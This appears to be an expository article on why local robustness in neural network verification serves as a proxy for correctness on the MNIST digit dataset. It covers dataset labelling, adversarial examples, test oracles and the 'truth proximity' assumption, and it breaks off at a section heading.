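# Robustness as a substitute for correctness in image classification: the case of MNIST

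## Digits, classifiers and specifications

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as the name of an animal or a digit from 0 to 9. Most image classifiers are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts thousands or millions of numbers inside the network until its labels agree with those on a large set of example images. For images outside that set, there is no definition of the right label to check the program against. Researchers in neural network verification, who try to prove facts about such programs, therefore usually check robustness, meaning that the label stays the same when the image changes slightly. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) calls robustness the most-studied correctness property of neural networks. However, a robust classifier can still give wrong labels, and one that gives the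 right labels may not be robust. The MNIST handwritten digits are useful for studying this difference because the classifiers that read them are small enough to analyze exactly.

### The MNIST images

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training classifiers and 10,000 for testing them. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in all, and has a label from 0 to 9. According to *THE MNIST DATABASE*, the web page from which LeCun, Cortes and Burges distributed the images, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had collected handwriting from Census Bureau employees, which it intended for training, and from high-school students, which it intended for testing. The employees wrote much more cleanly, so the test digits were harder than the training digits. LeCun and colleagues mixed the two groups in each set and made sure that no writer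 appears in both sets.

They also standardised the images by scaling each black-and-white digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box, which left grey edges on the strokes, and then placing its centre of mass at the centre of a 28 by 28 field. Each pixel holds a whole number from 0 for white background to 255 for black ink. Robustness researchers usually divide these numbers by 255, so that every pixel lies between 0 and 1.

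The test set, like the training set, once had 60,000 images. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, reconstructed the 50,000 that the creators never distributed and traced the official test images to their writers. The first 5,001 come from students and the remaining 4,999 from Census employees (the creators' page has this the wrong way round). This matters a little for robustness research because many experiments use only a hundred images or so, and anyone who takes them from the front of the file gets images from the harder half.

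### Classifiers and accuracy

A classifier is a function f that takes an image x and returns a label f(x). An MNIST classifier computes ten scores, one for each digit, and returns the digit with the largest score. If the score for 7 is 4.1, the score for 1 is 3.8 and all the others are lower, then f(x) = 7, even though the margin is narrow. Many networks convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, but this does not change their order, so the label stays the same.

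*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) uses a network small enough to describe in full, with layers of size 784-64-32-10. The 784 inputs are the pixels. Each of the 64 units in the next layer multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, which makes it a rectified linear unit (ReLU). The 32 units of the third layer do the same with the 64 outputs, and the last layer combines those 32 numbers into ten scores. The classifier has 52,650 weights and constants in total, and no part of it resembles a description of a 7.

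The correct label, or ground truth, of an image x is c(x). MNIST includes this label for every image, so anyone can measure the accuracy of f by running it on the 10,000 test images and counting how often f(x) matches the stored label. The MNIST creators' page lists error rates from 12% for a simple linear classifier down to 0.23% for a committee of 35 neural networks. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that people recognise essentially all the digits in MNIST and that most researchers consider the dataset too easy for current work.

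Accuracy is measured on stored images, and it can change even on other images from the same source. When Yadav and Bottou trained a version of LeNet-5, a well-known network from the 1990s, it got 0.82% of the official test images wrong and 1.08% of the 50,000 recovered ones. That gap is small, but only 70,000 images have an official label, out of about 10^1888 possible images (256 values for each of 784 pixels). Nearly all the rest are meaningless noise with no correct label, but they also include the digits that people will write in the future.

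### What a specification looks like

Some programs don't need labelled examples because there is a precise statement of the right answer, called a specification. A specification usually has a precondition, which defines the inputs it covers, and a postcondition, which the output for those inputs must meet.

For a program that sorts lists of numbers, the precondition is that the input is a list of numbers. The postcondition is that the output contains the same numbers, each the same number of times, in order from smallest to largest. Any output that meets this postcondition is correct. For the input 3, 1, 2, 1, the output 1, 1, 2, 3 passes, while 1, 2, 3 fails because it is missing a 1, and 3, 1, 1, 2 fails because it is out of order. A few lines of code can check the output for any list, including lists that nobody has sorted before, without using any information about how the sorting program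 works.

It is sometimes possible to prove that a program meets its specification on every input. Albarghouthi traces the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1949 proved that a short routine always stops and returns the factorial of its input. Turing could do this because the factorial has a mathematical definition. There is no such definition of a handwritten 7, so verification researchers write specifications for other properties of a classifier, mainly robustness. To define robustness precisely, they need a measure of how much an image has changed.

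### Distance and the ε-ball

The usual measure on MNIST is the L∞ distance (read "L-infinity"), the largest change to any single pixel:

d(x, x′) = max over all pixels i of |x_i − x′_i|

The L∞ distance between two images is the largest change in any single pixel. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) compares several distances and notes that a limit on L∞ restricts how much each pixel may change but lets all of them change by that much at once. The ε-ball around an image x is the set of all images within distance ε of x.

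At ε = 0.1, every pixel may change by a tenth of the range from black to white, which is 25 of the 255 steps in the original files. A mid-grey pixel at 0.5 can end up anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. A white background pixel at 0 can only darken, to 0.1 at most, since no image has values below 0. An image therefore stays inside the ball if its entire background turns faintly grey or if faint specks appear all over it. A single black dot on a white background puts the image outside the ball, because that pixel changes by 1. Shifting the digit sideways by one pixel normally puts the image far outside too, although a person would hardly notice. The L∞ distance is convenient to compute with, but it only roughly matches what people notice.

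With this distance, robustness becomes a specification of the same kind as the one for sorting. Albarghouthi writes it out for an MNIST image and ε = 0.1:

- Precondition: x′ is an image in which every pixel is within 0.1 of the same pixel in x.
- Postcondition: f(x′) = f(x).

This is local robustness at x. A computer can check both the precondition, which compares pixel values, and the postcondition, which compares two outputs of the classifier. Neither refers to the correct digit. A counterexample is an image that meets the precondition but breaks the postcondition, and a verifier is a program that tries either to find a counterexample or to prove that none exists. There are too many images to check one at a time. Even if pixels are limited to the 256 values used in the original files, each pixel can take at least 26 values inside the ball, which makes more than 10^1100 images around every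 test digit.

### Adversarial examples

Robustness became a research topic because accurate classifiers turned out to lack it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that they could make a network mislabel an image it had classified correctly by changing the image so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. They called the altered images adversarial examples and produced them for every image they tried, on every network they studied, including networks for MNIST and much larger ones for photographs.

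They picked an image x and a wrong label l, then searched for the smallest change r for which f(x + r) = l while all pixels stayed between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used a standard optimisation routine to find a good approximation. One of their MNIST networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, had a test error of 1.64%. An average distortion of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger disturbance, caused no errors on the same images, so a test using only random noise would have made the network look stable.

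In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that deliberate changes have a much larger effect than random ones because networks add up their inputs in a largely linear way. Suppose a unit has 784 weights with an average size of 0.05. If every pixel moves by 0.1 in the direction that raises the unit's total, the total can rise by as much as 784 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 3.9. Random changes raise some terms and lower others, so most of the effect cancels. This explanation also led Goodfellow and colleagues to a much faster way of producing adversarial examples.

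Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as an average over all the pixels, so a few pixels could change much more than the rest. Much of the later work on MNIST, including nearly all the verification work, instead uses the L∞ limit on how much each pixel can change.

### Why researchers still use MNIST

MNIST is no longer much use as a test of computer vision. In the manual of CAISAR, a platform for checking properties of machine-learning programs, *(Local) Robustness of MNIST dataset* describes the images as "mostly irrelevant" for comparing vision models but still valuable for checking robustness with formal methods. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018), a paper on exact analysis, also uses MNIST, because a network smaller than image classification normally requires can still reach near-perfect accuracy on it.

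Small networks matter because they have fewer ReLUs. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input along, or off, giving zero. Once the state of every ReLU is fixed, the network becomes a linear formula, and finding the worst image in the ε-ball is routine. But even the small 784-64-32-10 network has 96 ReLUs, and so up to 2^96 combinations of states, roughly 8 followed by 28 zeros. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) points out that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no one knows a method that stays fast on every network as networks grow.

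On MNIST, the number of combinations of ReLU on/off states to check is often manageable. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) analysed a classifier with 4,804 ReLUs at ε = 0.1. For a typical test image, they could prove that all but about 121 of the ReLUs stay on or stay off throughout the ε-ball, which left few enough combinations for a computer to search. In about ten hours on eight processors, they found either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists for each of the 10,000 test images. The search was easier because they chose a network trained for robustness. A second network of identical shape, trained by a different method, took nearly forty times as long per image, and some of its images remained undecided at the time limit.

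Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, but they are still tested on MNIST. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give an example of a single verification task that consists of an MNIST classifier, one image, a value of ε and a time limit. Three of the competition's thirty benchmarks use MNIST networks. One of these networks has about 575,000 parameters, while the competition's largest network, a classifier for photographs, has 138 million. *SART* (2026) proposes a new way to reduce the on-or-off choices and tests it on six MNIST networks with five to ten layers of at most 200 units, using 100 correctly classified images for each network.

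Exact methods still fail fairly often on harder images. Ladner and colleagues report a trial that gave a leading verifier 1,000 seconds for each image from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On one network, it ran out of time for 14% of the images. A researcher who wants to compare robustness with correctness needs to know for certain whether a counterexample exists, and finding out takes little computation on MNIST.

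People want a digit classifier to give the right label, whereas a verifier checks that the label does not change for nearby images. The two properties are linked by the assumption, already present in the 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues, that a change too small to notice does not change the correct label.

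## Why no program defines the correct label

A verifier could check a digit classifier for correctness if it had a program that takes an image and a label and decides whether the label is correct. Such a program would be an executable ground-truth predicate. For sorting, a few lines of code do this job. For handwritten digits nobody has written one, and the argument that nobody is likely to has three premises:

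1. What the writer meant, or what readers see, settles which label is correct.
2. No one has a rule over pixels that captures what writers mean or readers see.
3. A program that reliably decided whether a label is correct would itself be a digit classifier, so checking f against it would only compare two classifiers.

Seshia, Desai and colleagues took a similar view of perception in general in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They write that if a network performs a task that mimics human perception, a formal specification of that task is "very hard, if not impossible" to produce. They suggest specifying the larger system instead, such as an emergency braking system that uses a network to detect obstacles in camera images. The specification requires the car to stay more than a fixed minimum distance from other objects while it is moving. Engineers can state and measure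 that requirement without defining what a pedestrian looks like. An MNIST classifier isn't part of a larger system that could be specified this way, and its only job is to give the label that a person would give.

### A network with a written specification

Some networks have specifications that refer to the right answer. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and engineers have built neural networks to do its work. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the oldest benchmark in the field. Each network takes five measurements of the aircraft and an intruder (a distance, two angles and two speeds) and chooses one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

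The engineers who designed the software also wrote down properties that the network must have. Property 3 is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". Katz and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark in 2017 with a verifier called Reluplex, turned this into inequalities:

- Precondition: the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and within 0.06 radians of straight ahead. Its heading differs from the aircraft's by at least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly opposite. The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more.
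- Postcondition: "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest of the five scores (in these networks the lowest score wins).

This requirement rules out only one advisory in one kind of encounter, so a network could meet it and still turn the wrong way. But it is a requirement about the correct output, and the engineers could write it without labelled examples because each input has its own physical meaning. A distance of 1,500 feet means the same thing whatever the other four inputs are, whereas a dark pixel in the middle of an MNIST image could be part of a 1, a 3 or an 8, depending on the other 783 pixels.

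Cordeiro and colleagues call properties like this domain-specific. They classify local robustness as a geometric property, which is defined without reference to what the data mean.

### Writers and readers

The first premise relies on the writer's intention matching the reader's judgement. The two usually match, but a student who means to write a 4 may produce a shape that everyone reads as a 9. The correct label then depends on whether the writer's intention or the reader's judgement counts. A post office would want the digit that the writer meant, but it can only infer that digit from the ink.

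Wilkinson, Garris and Geist (1992) met this problem while preparing the students' digits at NIST and discuss it in *Machine-Assisted Human Classification of Segmented Characters for OCR Testing and Training*. They grant that, philosophically, one could hold that only the writer's intention matters. In practice they could not rely on intention, because people who copy digits from a form sometimes swap them, and some write wrong or ambiguous digits on purpose.

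Defining the correct label as the digit the writer intended also creates a mathematical problem, because c(x) may not have a single value. Wilkinson and colleagues call two images writer-ambiguous if their writers meant different characters but shifting, rotating or slanting the images makes them identical. In the extreme case, the two images already match in every pixel, so no function of the pixels can return the intended digit for both. Wilkinson and colleagues also drew four shapes that together can stand for all ten digits: one can be read as a 1 or a 7, one as a 3 or a 5, one as a 4 or a 9, and one as a 0, 2, 6 or 8.

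The information needed to label a digit sometimes lies outside its image. *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (Wagstaff, 2025) shows a five-digit number whose last digit could be a 5 or a 9. When the other four digits come from random writers, they don't help identify it. When the same person wrote all five digits, the number includes a clear 9 that looks different from the last digit, which makes a 5 more likely. The stored label is 5. An MNIST classifier sees each digit alone, so it can't make this comparison.

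Readers' judgements can also be inconsistent. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that someone might read a shape as a 9 in isolation but accept it as a 4 on a screen full of 4s, and that two people may read the same isolated shape differently. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied such differences using images generated to be hard, for example by steering them towards a 3 for one classifier and a 7 for another. They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people on 19,943 images, about six per image, and the answers varied on more than half of them.

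Some of this variation came from consistent differences between people. Wei and colleagues trained one network on everybody's answers and then adapted a copy to each participant. The personal copies predicted their own participant's answers about 5% more accurately on average, and did better for 241 of the 246 people. They would have had nothing to learn if the disagreements had been pure guesswork. "What readers see" therefore depends a little on who the readers are, at least for images made to divide them.

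Most real digits are not ambiguous. Wilkinson and colleagues expected any reasonable set of readers to agree on the majority of them, since handwriting has always been under pressure to be legible. The premise that no program defines the correct label still holds for those digits. For the rest, ambiguity makes a definition harder to write, because whoever writes it must also decide whose reading counts.

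### Partial rules

Some rules over pixels are quite good. For example, a program can treat every pixel above 0.5 as ink and count the areas that the ink encloses. An 8 normally has two, a 0, 6 or 9 has one, and a 1, 3, 5 or 7 has none. The program could then reject the label 8 for any image with no enclosed area.

However, people often leave a small gap at the top of an 8, and readers still see an 8. Some writers put a loop in their 2s, and a 4 may be open or closed at the top. Changing one pixel can open or close a loop. A programmer could add exceptions for these cases, and further exceptions to those, but the program would gradually become a hand-written digit classifier.

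Other partial rules use knowledge about where the digits appear. Wagstaff assembled 10,000 five-digit US ZIP codes, each from one writer's digits, and ran several classifiers on them one digit at a time. The best one got 2.99% of the codes wrong. About half of its wrong answers (1.48% of all codes) were numbers that the postal service does not use, so checking them against a list of valid codes catches these errors without looking at the image. The other half (1.51%) were valid codes for the wrong place, which this check cannot catch.

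Other rules apply to pairs of images. Seshia and colleagues describe semantic invariance, the requirement that a network give the same output for all inputs that are equivalent for the task. For instance, moving or resizing a car in a photograph should not affect whether the network detects a car, and a 7 shifted by two pixels is still a 7. Such a rule requires both images to have the same label but doesn't specify which label is correct.

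A full specification would also need a precondition to separate digits from meaningless images. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a specification should cover only the inputs a network will receive in use, and that those inputs usually have no precise mathematical definition. Researchers approximate these inputs with small regions around the images they already have.

*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) tests 16 programs that try to flag inputs a network is likely to get wrong. The ones that work by detecting unfamiliar inputs could not pick out ambiguous digits that resemble the ordinary data, so they cannot be used to restrict a specification to images with one clear label.

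### Checking a label is as hard as finding one

Suppose P(x, y) is a program that returns "true" exactly when y is the correct label of x. A classifier can then run P(x, 0), P(x, 1) and so on up to P(x, 9), and return the label that passes. It needs at most ten runs and makes no mistakes on images with exactly one correct label. Conversely, any classifier g gives a predicate that tests whether g(x) = y.

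A program that checks whether a list has been sorted correctly is not a practical basis for a program that sorts. The sorting program would have to try every order until one passed the check, and 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders. The checker can be simple because another program finds the right order. A digit classifier has only ten possible outputs, so nearly all the difficulty is in recognising the right one, and a checker would have to do that too. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, likewise remark that specifying the task in terms of the inputs is no easier than programming a solution to it.

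A perfect digit classifier P may still exist, and some future network might be one. But nobody could confirm this without already having a way to tell correct labels from incorrect ones, which is what P was supposed to provide.

Checking f against an imperfect predicate only shows where the two disagree. Suppose f gets 1% of images wrong and the predicate is another classifier, g, that gets 0.5% wrong. They disagree on between 0.5% and 1.5% of images, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. The comparison misses an error when both give the same wrong label, and it counts a mistake against f when f is right and g is wrong. As f improves, a larger share of the disagreements come from errors by g.

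Even so, a strong model can be a useful test oracle, meaning whatever decides in practice whether an output is right. But an oracle's answers can be wrong, so they don't define the correct label. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) asked people to relabel a sample of computer-generated digits whose labels came from the probabilities of an MNIST classifier. The label that most people chose differed from the classifier's for about a third of the images. These digits were ambiguous by design, so the figure would be far lower for ordinary handwriting, but researchers most need an oracle for hard images.

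### How MNIST got its labels

Researchers use the labels stored with the MNIST images in place of a predicate. People assigned these labels, with some help from a machine.

According to Wagstaff, the US Census Bureau asked NIST in the late 1980s for data to compare programs that read handwriting, since such a program could save a lot of labour on census forms. NIST gave each writer a form that included 130 digits to copy, 13 of each. The collection averages about 113 digits per writer, and Wagstaff suggests that incomplete forms and illegible entries may explain the gap. NIST (1995) released the whole collection as Special Database 19, which has over 800,000 images of letters and digits with "hand checked classifications".

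Wilkinson and colleagues report that a program proposed labels for the Census employees' digits by cutting each field of the form into separate characters and matching them, in order, with the string the writer had been asked to copy. The cutting went wrong for 11.2% of characters. If the program split a 0 into two pieces, for example, the second piece would take the next digit's label, and every later label in the field could be off by one. One laboratory worker therefore compared each character with its proposed label and kept the label, changed it or threw the image out. The training set had more than 300,000 characters, and the job took about six months.

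NIST did not have time to repeat this for the high-school students' digits. By then it had a program that recognised handwritten characters correctly about 90% of the time, and the staff used its outputs as first guesses. In a checking pass, a person looked at up to 1,024 images with the same proposed label on one screen and marked any that did not belong. In a correcting pass, a person saw the marked images one at a time and could accept, relabel or reject each. Several people took part, and some images went back and forth because the checkers disagreed. The remaining images were accepted or rejected in a final pass.

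MNIST takes half of its images from each group, so about half of its labels started as the output of a classifier. People then confirmed or replaced these labels, but they could easily overlook a 4 that looked like a 9 among a thousand other 4s. Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledged this bias and did not test the student set for ambiguous images.

Both procedures also removed images that the staff could not decide how to label, so the remaining digits are clearer than those people actually write. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* contrasts MNIST with an older set of US Postal Service digits, in which people cannot recognise a noticeable share of the images.

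### Wrong and disputed labels

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets. Having people check every image was impractical, so they used a classifier to choose which ones people should check. The probabilities for each test image came from a version of the classifier that had not been trained on that image. They flagged images where the classifier gave the stored label a low probability and another label a high one.

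In the MNIST test set this flagged 100 of the 10,000 images. Five crowd workers saw each one and chose between the stored label, the classifier's label, both and neither. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five supported it. On that rule 85 of the labels were right and 15 were wrong:

| Outcome for the 15 images | Number |
|---|---|
| Most workers chose the classifier's label | 10 |
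| Most workers chose neither label | 3 |
| No majority | 2 |

MNIST's error rate of 0.15% was the lowest of the ten datasets, which averaged at least 3.3%. This rate is a lower bound because nobody rechecked the 9,900 images that the classifier did not flag. The classifier would not have flagged a wrong label that it had learned to reproduce.

Fifteen images are very few for most purposes. If wrong labels are spread evenly through the test set, a robustness experiment on 100 images has about a one in seven chance of including any. But they matter for the most accurate classifiers. Wagstaff gives the best accuracy on the official test set as 99.87%, or 13 mistakes. A classifier with that score must agree with the stored label on at least two of the 15 images where most people did not, so a higher score at that level does not necessarily mean that the classifier reads digits better.

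Pavlovic and colleagues measured how much people differ in labeling MNIST digits. They collected around six opinions on each of about 3,000 images. Participants answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9, so they could accept two digits or none. They were unanimous on 60% of the images, and their majority label differed from the stored label on about 3%.

Those shares do not describe MNIST as a whole, because Pavlovic and colleagues deliberately included many images that a small network had found hard to learn. They also trained a version of LeNet on about 2,100 of the images with the original labels. It matched the original label on 72% of the test images that participants had disagreed about, compared with 94% of those they had all agreed on. Many of a digit classifier's "mistakes" are therefore on images whose labels are open to question.

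In 1992, Wilkinson and colleagues warned that an error rate on isolated characters means little until people have read the same characters, one at a time and without context. In the competition they were writing about, the best program misread 1.6% of the students' digits and 21 others misread between 3.2% and 5.1%, but nobody knew how many a person would have misread.

### The test oracle problem

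Software engineers faced the same difficulty long before neural networks became common. Testing a program requires an oracle, which is a way to decide whether the program's output for a given input is right. In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker called a program non-testable if it has no oracle or if using one would take an impractical amount of effort. Her examples include programs written to find an answer nobody knows, as in much scientific computing, and programs that produce too much output for anyone to check in full.

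A digit classifier belongs mostly with the second kind. A person can label almost any single image in a moment. Northcutt and colleagues paid their workers $7.20 an hour and allowed five seconds per image, or one cent per judgement. At that rate, five judgements on each of the 10,000 test images would cost about $500. But the ε-ball around even one digit contains too many images to label on any budget.

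Weyuker suggested checking such programs by having a second team write an independent program for the same task and comparing the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong. The method works best when the two programs fail in different ways, which is hard to arrange for classifiers because they usually learn from the same labelled images. Northcutt and colleagues found that, on two sets of photographs, larger networks reproduced the systematic errors in the stored labels more often than smaller ones did. Two large networks could therefore agree because both had learned the same error.

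*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a 2015 survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, sorts oracles by where their answers come from. Some come from a written specification, which MNIST lacks. Some are implicit, because any tester would count a crash as a failure, or in this case an output that is not a digit. People can also act as oracles, as they did for the stored labels. Testers derive the rest from other information, such as earlier versions of the program or known relations between its outputs.

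### Metamorphic testing

T. Y. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed metamorphic testing in 1998 for programs whose individual outputs are hard to check. The tester runs the program on one input, changes the input in a known way, runs the program again and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be.

The standard example is a program that computes the sine of an angle. Few people know the sine of 1 radian offhand, but sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so a tester can run the program on 1 and on π − 1, about 2.1416, and compare the outputs. The program passes if both outputs are 0.8415. If they are 0.8415 and 0.8300, at least one is wrong, although the test does not show which. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, since a program that returned 0 for every angle would also pass.

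When a tester changes an image, the expected label may change too. If a digit classifier labels an image 6 and the tester turns the image upside down, the expected label is 9. For most changes that testers try, such as small shifts or slightly thicker strokes, the expected label stays the same.

Local robustness is a metamorphic relation of this sort, with every image in the ε-ball as a changed input. Seshia and colleagues give a more general version, which requires f(x₁) and f(x₂) to be similar whenever x₁ and x₂ are within a given distance. The local version fixes one image, so a verifier needs to run f on that image only once. If the result is 7, the verifier then checks that f gives 7 throughout the ball. Because the 7 comes from the classifier, the check also works on unlabelled images.

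An ordinary metamorphic test checks a handful of changed inputs, while a verifier covers every input in the ball. The difference is large for images because random changes can miss errors that a deliberate search finds, as they did in the experiment by Szegedy and colleagues.

When a verifier finds a counterexample x′, the tester can reason as with the sine program. If x and x′ have the same correct label, f must be wrong on at least one of them, even if nobody knows what that label is. The sine relation has been proved for every angle, but there is no such proof that two images within ε of each other show the same digit.

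## The assumption that nearby images share a label

A proof of local robustness shows that a classifier gives one label throughout the ε-ball. The proof says nothing about correctness unless the correct label is also the same throughout the ball. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call this assumption truth proximity. For an image x and a distance ε, it is the condition that

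c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ in the ε-ball around x.

Local robustness is truth proximity with the classifier f in place of the true labelling c. A verifier can check local robustness because a computer can run f. Without a way to compute c, researchers have to justify truth proximity in some other way, usually by looking at a few altered images.

Suppose a test image shows a 7, f labels it 7, and a verifier proves that f returns 7 throughout the ball around it. If truth proximity holds in that ball, every image in it shows a 7 and f classifies them all correctly. Otherwise, f mislabels at least one image in the ball as a 7.

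According to Diochnos and colleagues, the assumption holds in some natural cases, such as when the images look alike to people and people's judgement defines the correct label, but not in general. It often fails in the tasks they study, where the inputs are strings of bits and the correct answer is "yes" if certain bits are all 1. With three such bits, flipping a single bit, the smallest possible change, can change the correct answer for half of all strings, namely those in which two or three of these bits are 1. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on the task as well as on the size of the change.

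### Why small changes seem safe

*The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) explains that researchers use small balls because human observers agree that all the images inside a small enough ball should have the same class.

The pixel values of MNIST images make this assumption plausible. Inside the ε-ball, a white pixel (0) can rise no higher than ε and a fully black one (1) can fall no lower than 1 − ε, so they still differ by at least 1 − 2ε, or 0.8 when ε = 0.1. A reader sees the same dark shape on a slightly dirty background. A program could recover most of the original by treating every pixel above 0.5 as ink. Only pixels that started between 0.4 and 0.6, mostly on the edges of strokes, could cross that threshold.

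The guaranteed difference is only 0.4 at ε = 0.3 and 0.2 at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.3, pixels that started between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross 0.5. The argument also depends on the digit. If a few grey pixels at the top of a 4 nearly close it into a 9, those pixels decide the label, and they are also the ones that a small change can push across 0.5.

Goodfellow and Papernot call the usual balls "somewhat arbitrary and conservative". They expect the region in which the true label stays the same to be larger than the ball and less regular in shape. For instance, a 7 shifted by two pixels is still a 7, although it is normally far outside the ball. Truth proximity requires only that the ball lie inside this region, so a researcher can make the assumption safer by choosing a smaller ε.

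But the robustness proof then covers fewer images. In the original MNIST files, pixel values come in steps of 1/255. If ε is smaller than that, the only image with such pixel values in the ball is x itself. Truth proximity is then certain, but a robustness proof gives no more information than running f on x.

Another limitation, which Goodfellow and Papernot point out, is that nobody can list every image around which a classifier's answer should stay the same, because nobody can foresee every digit people will write. A better choice of ε would not remove this limitation. A newly written 7 will normally be outside the balls around all the stored 7s.

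### Where the assumption must fail

At ε = 0.5, the assumption can hold for images of at most one digit. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a uniformly grey image in which every pixel is 0.5 differs from any other image by at most 0.5 at each pixel. The grey image is therefore in the ball around every image. If truth proximity held around both a 3 and a 5, the grey image would have to be both a 3 and a 5, and the same is true of any other two digits. If the grey image shows no digit, the assumption fails for all ten.

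For smaller values of ε, the argument takes several steps. No two images are more than 1 apart. Let x be any 3 and y any 5, and move from one to the other in ten equal steps:

z_k = x + (k/10)(y − x), for k = 0, 1, …, 10

The path starts at z_0 = x and ends at z_10 = y. A pixel that is white in the 3 and black in the 5 takes the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A pixel that is 0.8 in the 3 and 0.3 in the 5 falls by 0.05 at each step. No pixel moves by more than 0.1 per step, so each image is in the ball of radius 0.1 around the one before it. If truth proximity held around every image at ε = 0.1, then

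c(x) = c(z_1) = c(z_2) = … = c(z_9) = c(y),

and the 3 would be a 5. The same path exists between any two images, so all images would share one label. At least one step on the path must therefore change the correct label or lead to an image with no correct label.

A smaller ε only makes the path longer. It takes 100 steps at ε = 0.01, and 255 steps if each pixel in the original files changes by at most one grey level per step. Truth proximity therefore fails around at least one image for every ε large enough to allow any change.

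If the correct label is the one that most readers choose, it has to change somewhere between the 3 and the 5, even if readers become unsure gradually. Near that place, readers are divided. Suppose 95% of readers call the first image a 3 and none call the last one a 3. Over ten steps, at least one step must lower that share by 9.5 percentage points or more. Over 255 steps, the average fall is less than 0.4 points, and there may be no step at which anybody notices a difference.

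The arithmetic is therefore consistent with the assumption that nearby images share a label around clear digits, which are some distance from any change of label. The MNIST test images suit this assumption because NIST's staff threw out images that they could not decide how to label. Some ambiguous digits remain, and the assumption may fail around them at ε = 0.1 or less.

### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

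The ten-step argument also applies to f. If a classifier were locally robust at ε = 0.1 around every image, it would give the same label to all eleven images on the path, and therefore to every image. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) state this result as "No useful classifier can be robust everywhere" and give it as the reason researchers commonly check robustness for individual outputs.

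Their own program does this by comparing scores. It computes a limit on how fast the difference between any two scores can change as the image changes. It then certifies an output if the highest score exceeds every other score by more than that limit times ε. The program uses the ordinary straight-line distance between images, but the principle is the same. An image on the border between two labels has two equal top scores, so the program does not certify it.

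An earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues wrongly accepted any output in which all the scores were equal. Tobler and colleagues searched for images that scored zero for every digit, and the certifier declared these images robust at any ε. No classifier that uses more than one label can be robust at every ε, because a large enough ball around any image contains every other image. When all ten scores are tied, even a tiny change to the image can usually give a different digit the highest score.

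### How far apart the digits are

If two stored images with different labels were very close, truth proximity would fail for at least one of them. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) looked for such pairs in four datasets. For each training image, they used an exact search to find the nearest training image with a different label, measured by L∞ distance. The table compares the distance between the closest pair in each dataset with the ε that researchers typically use. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains some of the classes of a much larger photo collection.

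| Dataset | Typical ε | Closest pair with different labels | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.3685 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

Yang and colleagues also compared the MNIST test images with the training images and found that the closest pair with different labels was 0.812 apart. SVHN, a dataset of photographs, contains a duplicated image with more than one label, which contradicts truth proximity at every ε, including zero. The figure of 0.094 for SVHN leaves out three of its 73,257 training images.

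Half the distance between the two images in a pair matters because their midpoint, the image in which every pixel is the average of theirs, is that far from each. For the closest MNIST pair, the midpoint is at most 0.3685 from each image. At ε = 0.1 or 0.3 it lies outside both balls, and no image is in the balls of two training images with different labels. At ε = 0.4 the midpoint is in both balls but can't have both labels, so truth proximity fails for at least one of the two images, provided that their stored labels are correct.

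Researchers still test classifiers at that distance. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) evaluates classifiers that compare each image with learned examples against the fast attack that Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014. The best one keeps about 81% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.20 and about 43% at ε = 0.40. Some of the answers counted as wrong at ε = 0.40 may be for images that no longer clearly show the original digit.

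### Why the gaps do not settle the labels

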